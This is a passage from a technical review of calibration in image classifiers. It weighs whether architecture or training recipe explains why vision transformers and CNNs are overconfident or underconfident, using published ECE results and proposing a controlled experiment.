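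When temperature scaling doesn't improve calibration, another possible reason is that the temperature was poorly fitted. Ao and colleagues report that scaling lowered EfficientNet's ECE only from 14.5% to 14.4%, although the network was strongly underconfident and a temperature below 1 should have helped. Their own method, which adjusts the temperature slightly for each class, reduced ECE to 1.4%.

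The table shows both underconfidence and overconfidence for ViT-B/16. Kim and colleagues found underconfidence using the weights that come with the PyTorch library. Hekler and colleagues found overconfidence using weights from another library, pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Both networks have the same architecture, so the difference must come from their training or from the measurement.

Some recent papers still repeat the earlier result. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) states it as a general rule, describing ViTs as "inherently better calibrated than CNNs", while *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites Minderer and colleagues for a more cautious version, limited to in-distribution data. Neither statement rests on a new comparison of the two designs. The 2026 satellite study by Lehmann and colleagues included a Swin transformer, whose response to temperature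 scaling suggests that it too was underconfident on clear images.

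## Whether architecture or training explains the difference

Minderer and colleagues attribute the differences between families of networks mainly to architecture. They argue by elimination:

1. Some families are better calibrated than others, even at the same accuracy.
2. Neither the size of the networks nor the number of pretraining images explains this.
3. Architecture is the explanation that remains.

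The measurements support the first two steps, although the pretraining tests covered only BiT. The third step holds only if the families differ in nothing else, but they also differ in how they were trained. Researchers usually download finished networks, each trained with the recipe its designers chose. These recipes vary in the loss, label smoothing, mixup and other augmentation, training length, fine-tuning and the kind of pretraining data.

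Hekler and colleagues compared six ImageNet networks that differed in both architecture and pretraining. ResNet-50 and Swin were trained only on the usual 1,000 classes. ViT and ConvNeXt were first trained on the full ImageNet collection, which has about 21,000 classes. BEiT and EVA also used the full collection, but their training began with filling in hidden parts of images. The three underconfident networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) had all been trained on the larger collection, but of the three overconfident ones, only ViT had. Each group contained one CNN and two transformers, so the use of convolution didn't distinguish them. Six networks are too few to settle whether architecture or training explains the difference, and Hekler and colleagues name architecture, pretraining data and training protocol as possible causes of the underconfidence without trying to separate them.

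The training recipe can change calibration about as much as architecture appears to. When Singh and colleagues changed only the training of a 50-layer CNN, its ECE on ImageNet ranged from 1.8% with mixup to 8.2% with focal loss. That range of 6.4 percentage points is wider than the 5.6-point difference between ViT and ConvNeXt in Hekler and colleagues' study.

Label smoothing, a common part of training recipes, could alone produce underconfidence of the size Hekler and colleagues found. Their ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and a mean confidence of about 77%. With 1,000 classes and smoothing of 0.1, a network minimises its expected loss by giving a class with true probability $p$ an output of $0.9p + 0.0001$. This would lower the mean confidence of an otherwise calibrated network from 86.2% to 77.6%, although the match with the ConvNeXt may be a coincidence.

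The next table uses invented signed gaps, in percentage points, to show why the usual comparisons can't tell the explanations apart.

| What matters | CNN, older recipe | CNN, newer recipe | Transformer, older recipe | Transformer, newer recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the recipe | +4 | −6 | +4 | −6 |
| Only the architecture | +4 | +4 | −6 | −6 |
| Both equally | +4 | −1 | −1 | −6 |

Comparing an older ResNet with a recent transformer gives only the first and last columns, which are the same in every row.

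ConvNeXt roughly fits the second column, because its recipe is close to that of the transformers. It is underconfident, so convolution alone doesn't make a network overconfident, and a network can be underconfident without attention. But ConvNeXt also borrows components from transformers, so either those or the recipe could be responsible. Distillation from a CNN turned DeiT-Ti, a small transformer, from underconfident to overconfident, so a transformer's architecture alone doesn't determine the direction of its calibration error.

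### Texture and shape

One proposed mechanism starts from a CNN's small filters, which easily detect fur or scales but not an animal's outline. Researchers test for this with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. A network's shape bias is the share of its decisions that follow the shape rather than the texture. According to *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2024), Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that CNNs, unlike people, rely strongly on texture, and Naseer and colleagues reported in 2021 that a small transformer, DeiT-S, was less biased towards texture than ResNet-50.

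Later comparisons that include newer CNNs don't separate the two architectures as clearly. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, measured how often 13 networks recognised the shape in such images. Among the CNNs, ConvNeXt-B scored 31% and the largest BiT 37%. Among the transformers, Swin-B scored 27%, ViT-B/16 31% and ViT-L/16 47%. Size also matters, and Vishniakov and colleagues cite a transformer with 22 billion parameters that reached a shape bias of 87%.

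Texture bias is also unlikely to cause miscalibration on ordinary test images, where texture predicts the class as well as it did in training. It can harm calibration when texture no longer predicts the class reliably, as happened with the background for the cow and camel classifier. If texture bias is the explanation, we should therefore expect overconfidence on the paintings and toys in ImageNet-R, but not on ImageNet itself.

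Vishniakov and colleagues measured shape bias and ECE in supervised networks, trained on labelled images, and in CLIP networks, trained to match images with their captions. The CLIP networks classified ImageNet images without fine-tuning.

| Network | Training | Shape bias | ECE, ImageNet | ECE, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | Supervised | 33% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| ViT-Base | Supervised | 40% | 4.3% | 4.1% |
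| ConvNeXt-Large | Supervised | 40% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| ViT-Large | Supervised | 51% | 4.7% | 3.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | CLIP | 46% | 8.5% | 14.1% |
| ViT-Base | CLIP | 46% | 7.3% | 13.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | CLIP | 57% | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| ViT-Large | CLIP | 54% | 3.0% | 9.4% |

Among the supervised networks, ConvNeXt relied more on texture than ViT of the same size but had a lower ECE, even on ImageNet-R. The CLIP networks relied less on texture than supervised networks of the same design and size but had a higher ECE on ImageNet-R. Within the supervised ConvNeXts, less reliance on texture did go with a lower ECE, as predicted. From the smallest to the largest, shape bias rose from 28% to 41% and ECE on ImageNet-R fell from 7.3% to 2.3%. However, the larger networks were also more accurate on ImageNet, so shape bias may not be the reason. Texture bias may add to overconfidence on some shifted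 images, but it doesn't explain the differences between architectures.

### Global attention

Attention lets each image patch use information from all the others, so a transformer might use all the evidence in an image instead of relying on one simple feature. Pinto and colleagues tested this by joining a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In the training images, each digit always appeared with the same kind of photograph, for example a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. They fine-tuned models on these images, then randomised one half at a time.

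With random photographs, all 13 networks were right at least 95% of the time. With random digits, their accuracy fell to between 48% and 53%, about what guessing would give. The transformers, like the CNNs, had used the digits and not the photographs. If a network's confidence stayed near 100% with random digits, it would be overconfident by almost 50 percentage points, but Pinto and colleagues didn't report confidence.

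They also measured reliance on backgrounds, by replacing each background with one from another image of the same class or of a random class. Accuracy was lower with random-class backgrounds than with same-class ones, by 2.9 to 3.6 percentage points for ConvNeXt, 4.0 to 4.5 for the transformers and 4.5 to 7.0 for BiT. The ConvNeXt networks, which have no attention, therefore relied least on backgrounds. The two tests make attention an unconvincing explanation for better calibration after a shift, and neither is relevant to underconfidence on ordinary images.

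### Bent paths through feature space

The account in *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* by Kim and colleagues does address underconfidence. It began with a puzzle. Low confidence normally means that an image lies close to a decision boundary, so a small change should be enough to alter the prediction. But transformers, although underconfident, needed larger changes than CNNs. Kim and colleagues investigated by following a network's features while they altered an image:

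1. For each pixel value, find whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Together these signs give a direction $d$, which attackers often use to cause errors.
2. Move the image along $d$ in 50 equal steps, by 0.05 in total on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.
3. After each step $n$, record the features $z^{(n)}$ that the last layer receives, and compute their latest movement, $m^{(n)} = z^{(n)} - z^{(n-1)}$.
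4. Calculate the angle between successive movements,

$$\theta^{(n)} = \arccos\frac{m^{(n)} \cdot m^{(n+1)}}{\|m^{(n)}\|\,\|m^{(n+1)}\|}.$$

An angle of zero means that the features keep moving in a straight line. In ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, the direction hardly changed. In ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, the features turned sharply during the first steps and then moved almost straight. The angle between the first movement and the total movement rose and then settled, which shows that the path bent rather than zigzagged.

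Next, Kim and colleagues added a little random noise to each image before choosing the direction. The features then moved along a nearly straight path, and a much smaller change altered Swin-T's prediction. A decision boundary had been close all along, which fits the low confidence, but the bend in the original path had led the search away from it.

Attention can bend a path because it isn't linear. If a change $P$ is added to an input $X$, a convolution's output is the sum of its outputs for $X$ and $P$ separately. Attention scores multiply the input by itself, so they also contain products of $X$ and $P$. In Swin-T, an attention layer increased the first angle by 40 degrees on average, but GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, added 43 degrees, and layer normalisation added about 22. In ResNet50, ReLU added 19 degrees, while convolution and batch normalisation added nothing. ConvNeXt-Tiny has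 no attention but uses GELU and layer normalisation, and its features bent in much the same way as a transformer's.

This explains well how a network can be both underconfident and hard to fool, but it explains the underconfidence itself less well. Confidence depends on the logits at the image, not on the path leading away from it. Kim and colleagues measured the angles before the last layer, so doubling that layer's weights would leave every angle unchanged. But it would double the logits (ignoring the bias terms), which could turn underconfidence into overconfidence.

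The results for DeiT-Ti also make it doubtful that the bend in the path determines the direction of the error. Distillation reversed the direction of the network's miscalibration but lowered the effect of its attention layers only from 44 to 38 degrees, and that of GELU from 46 to 41. The distilled network's components still bent the path almost as much as those of Swin-T, which is underconfident. However, these figures are averages per layer with a wide spread, so they don't give the total bend.

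Kim and colleagues also trained a Swin-T for 300 epochs and found that the loss on images in strongly curved regions hardly fell after about epoch 30. Images that a network can't fit keep its logits from growing. Under plain cross-entropy, however, this would lower confidence only to the accuracy on the training images, and accuracy on new images is rarely higher. Marked underconfidence therefore suggests that something else in training also lowers confidence, such as label smoothing or augmentation that makes the training images harder than the test images. Kim and colleagues used pretrained weights for their main comparisons and left the effects of training recipes to future work.

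### Four families with similar pretraining

Pinto and colleagues object that earlier studies often compared transformers with outdated CNNs, or gave only the transformers extra pretraining. They instead compared two CNN families with two transformer families, all pretrained on the full ImageNet collection and fine-tuned on the usual 1,000 classes. Each network kept its own training recipe. The table gives the range of ECE within each family. ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of the ImageNet classes.

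| Test set | BiT (CNN) | ConvNeXt (CNN) | ViT | Swin (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3.5–9.4% | 2.3–2.9% | 1.4–1.8% | 5.5–8.4% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 8.5–15.8% | 2.9–4.0% | 4.7–5.3% | 3.0–4.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 12.2–15.8% | 2.6–3.0% | 3.1–5.2% | 2.1–2.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 29.9–42.9% | 7.5–8.3% | 12.0–22.9% | 6.2–8.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.4–31.5% | 8.9–11.2% | 10.7–13.0% | 7.8–8.7% |

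On ImageNet, Swin has a much higher ECE than ViT, and ConvNeXt falls between them. On three of the shifted sets, however, at least one size of Swin has the lowest ECE. Swin's ECE falls from ImageNet to ImageNet-R, which suggests that it was underconfident on ImageNet. Among these four families, whether a network uses attention is a poor guide to its calibration.

Much of BiT's apparent disadvantage against ViT came from how the researchers prepared the test images, which is part of neither architecture nor training. They had shrunk every image to the same size and cropped it. With the preparation that the software library recommends for each network, the smallest BiT's ECE on ImageNet fell from 3.5% to 1.6%, and its accuracy rose from 74% to 80%. Another BiT's ECE fell from 5.1% to 1.2%, slightly lower than either ViT's. The other families hardly changed.

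Pinto and colleagues also tested versions of ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B without the extra pretraining. This varies architecture and pretraining separately, but only for one pair of designs.

| Test set | ConvNeXt-B, pretrained | Swin-B, pretrained | ConvNeXt-B, not pretrained | Swin-B, not pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2.9% | 8.5% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 2.6% | 2.1% | 8.2% | 8.7% |
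| ImageNet-A | 8.3% | 8.6% | 22.6% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.9% | 7.5% | 22.8% | 22.8% |

On the three shifted sets, pretraining made a difference of 6 to 15 percentage points and architecture at most about 2. Part of the benefit came from higher accuracy, which leaves less room for overconfidence. On ImageNet itself, the two architectures differed by 5.6 points with pretraining and 1.8 without. Minderer and colleagues found no consistent effect of pretraining data, but they tested only BiT, on ImageNet and after temperature scaling. Pretraining may matter mainly when the data have shifted. Pinto and colleagues caution that three networks without pretraining (the third was a larger ConvNeXt) are too few for firm conclusions.

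### Supervised training against CLIP

Vishniakov and colleagues matched their networks more closely. The supervised ConvNeXt-Base and ViT-Base have almost the same number of parameters and both reach 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet. The CLIP versions reach 66% and 67%. Both supervised networks were slightly underconfident, while both CLIP networks were overconfident.

Training affected calibration more than architecture did. Switching from supervised training to CLIP raised the ECE on ImageNet by 6.0 percentage points for ConvNeXt-Base and 3.0 for ViT-Base, while the two architectures differed by less than 2 points under either kind of training. On ImageNet-R, the ECE differed by 9 to 11 points between the two kinds of training and by about 1 point between architectures. Lower accuracy could explain some of the CLIP networks' overconfidence on ImageNet, but they were more accurate than the supervised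 networks on ImageNet-R. Vishniakov and colleagues conclude that training data and objective may influence calibration more than architecture does.

This comparison can't show which part of the training is responsible, because CLIP differs from supervised training in its images, its objective and the absence of fine-tuning. CLIP training also doesn't always cause this much overconfidence. The larger CLIP networks, trained on about two billion captioned images instead of 400 million, had a lower ECE on ImageNet than supervised networks of the same size. Fine-tuning may be important, since networks pretrained without labels behaved much like supervised ones in preliminary tests. Vishniakov and colleagues suggest that the final supervised training on ImageNet made the two kinds of network similar.

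A small difference between the architectures remained. ConvNeXt had a lower ECE than the matching ViT in six of seven pairs, on both ImageNet and ImageNet-R, usually by one to two points. This favours convolution, whereas Minderer and colleagues found the opposite with older CNNs. But the supervised pairs also used different training recipes, and a gap of this size is small compared with the variation within a single architecture. The ConvNeXt-Base in this study had an ECE of 2.5%, while Hekler and colleagues measured 9.4% for theirs, even though both were trained on the full ImageNet collection.

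### Small transformers on CIFAR

Pretraining on a huge dataset can't be the only cause of underconfidence in transformers. Singh and colleagues compared CNNs with compact transformers of similar accuracy (CCT and CVT), which need no extra pretraining data.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 (CNN) | 95.7% | 2.7% |
| | CCT | 95.3% | 7.9% |
| | VGG-16 (CNN) | 93.7% | 4.8% |
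| | CVT | 92.6% | 6.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 (CNN) | 77.2% | 12.7% |
| | CCT | 77.3% | 5.7% |
| | VGG-16 (CNN) | 72.5% | 16.3% |
| | CVT | 73.0% | 4.2% |

The transformers were worse calibrated on CIFAR-10 and better on CIFAR-100. They were underconfident in most confidence bins. On CIFAR-10, some of CCT's calibration error must have been underconfidence, because its ECE was 7.9% and overconfidence alone could produce an ECE no higher than its error rate of 4.7%.

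The reversal between the datasets comes mostly from the CNNs, whose ECE rose much more on CIFAR-100 than the transformers' ECE changed. A model's error rate limits how overconfident it can be on average, and ResNet-50's error rate is 4% on CIFAR-10 and 23% on CIFAR-100. The error rate does not limit underconfidence in the same way. The transformers' better calibration relative to the CNNs on CIFAR-100 is therefore weak evidence about transformers themselves.

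These results don't isolate architecture either. Singh and colleagues report training the CNNs for 300 epochs with plain cross-entropy, but they don't describe how the transformers were trained. If the transformers were trained with label smoothing or mixup, that could explain their underconfidence. The CIFAR-10 results offer some evidence for this. CCT gave a random correct prediction higher confidence than a random wrong one only 89% of the time, which is close to the 90% for ResNet-50 with mixup and well below the 94% for ResNet-50 without it.

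### The reversal on medical images

The CNNs were better calibrated than the transformers on Hekler and colleagues' four medical tasks, although ViT was better calibrated than ConvNeXt on ImageNet before temperature scaling. Neither architecture is therefore better calibrated on all datasets.

Architecture could still have an effect that depends on the data. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolution suits medical images because it favours local patterns, captures both fine and coarse detail, and can reuse edge and texture detectors learned from ImageNet. They didn't test any of these explanations.

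Hekler and colleagues' test with corrupted skin images provides more evidence about training. As corruption increased, the ECE of ConvNeXt and BEiT fell on ImageNet but rose on skin lesions. The architectures were the same in both cases, apart from a new last layer, so architecture alone can't explain the fall on ImageNet. Hekler and colleagues attribute it to training, especially to extensive pretraining on similar images. All four networks went through the same two-stage fine-tuning, which may have removed much of the effect of their original training recipes. But their initial weights still differed, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

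### An experiment that could decide the matter

Research on robustness has tried to compare architectures under the same training recipe. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) compared DeiT-S with ResNet-50, which have similar size and accuracy. The transformer's supposed advantage against adversarial attacks disappeared once the CNN used the transformer's recipe. Its higher accuracy on shifted images remained, and the paper attributed this mainly to attention, based on ablations. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) then showed that redesigned CNNs with no attention could do better than transformers on shifted images. These studies measured accuracy, not calibration, but they show that whether architecture or training explains a difference can depend on the property measured.

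Hekler and colleagues call for controlled calibration experiments that vary architectural components, pretraining data, regularisation and optimisation separately, which they note would require large-scale training. A smaller version could start with four networks of similar size: a ResNet-50, the same network with GELU and layer normalisation, a ConvNeXt-Tiny and a DeiT-S. Training each network three times on the same ImageNet images with each of four recipes (plain cross-entropy, label smoothing, mixup, and label smoothing with mixup) would take 48 runs. With 50,000 test images, the sampling error of the signed gap would be below 0.2 percentage points at 80% accuracy, so differences between repeated runs would be the main source of uncertainty.

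If training recipes determine the direction of the error, all four networks should move from overconfidence towards underconfidence as regularisation increases. If the components matter, replacing ReLU and batch normalisation should lower the signed gap even with plain cross-entropy. If attention matters, DeiT-S and ConvNeXt-Tiny should differ in calibration under the same recipe. The effects may also combine. For example, label smoothing may lower confidence more in a transformer than in a CNN.

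Differences in accuracy would complicate the comparison. Pinto and colleagues note that DeiT performs much worse without its usual augmentation and long training, and a less accurate network can be more overconfident. The researchers would therefore need to save each network at several stages of training and compare versions with the same accuracy. They should also report the ECE after temperature scaling, because a training recipe may mainly raise or lower confidence while architecture affects the calibration errors that a single temperature can't remove.

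A pilot on CIFAR would need only two more kinds of run, a CCT trained with plain cross-entropy and a ResNet-50 trained with the CCT's recipe. If the CCT became overconfident and the ResNet-50 underconfident, the recipe would explain the direction of the calibration error in that setting. If the CCT stayed underconfident and the ResNet-50 overconfident, architecture would be the better explanation there.
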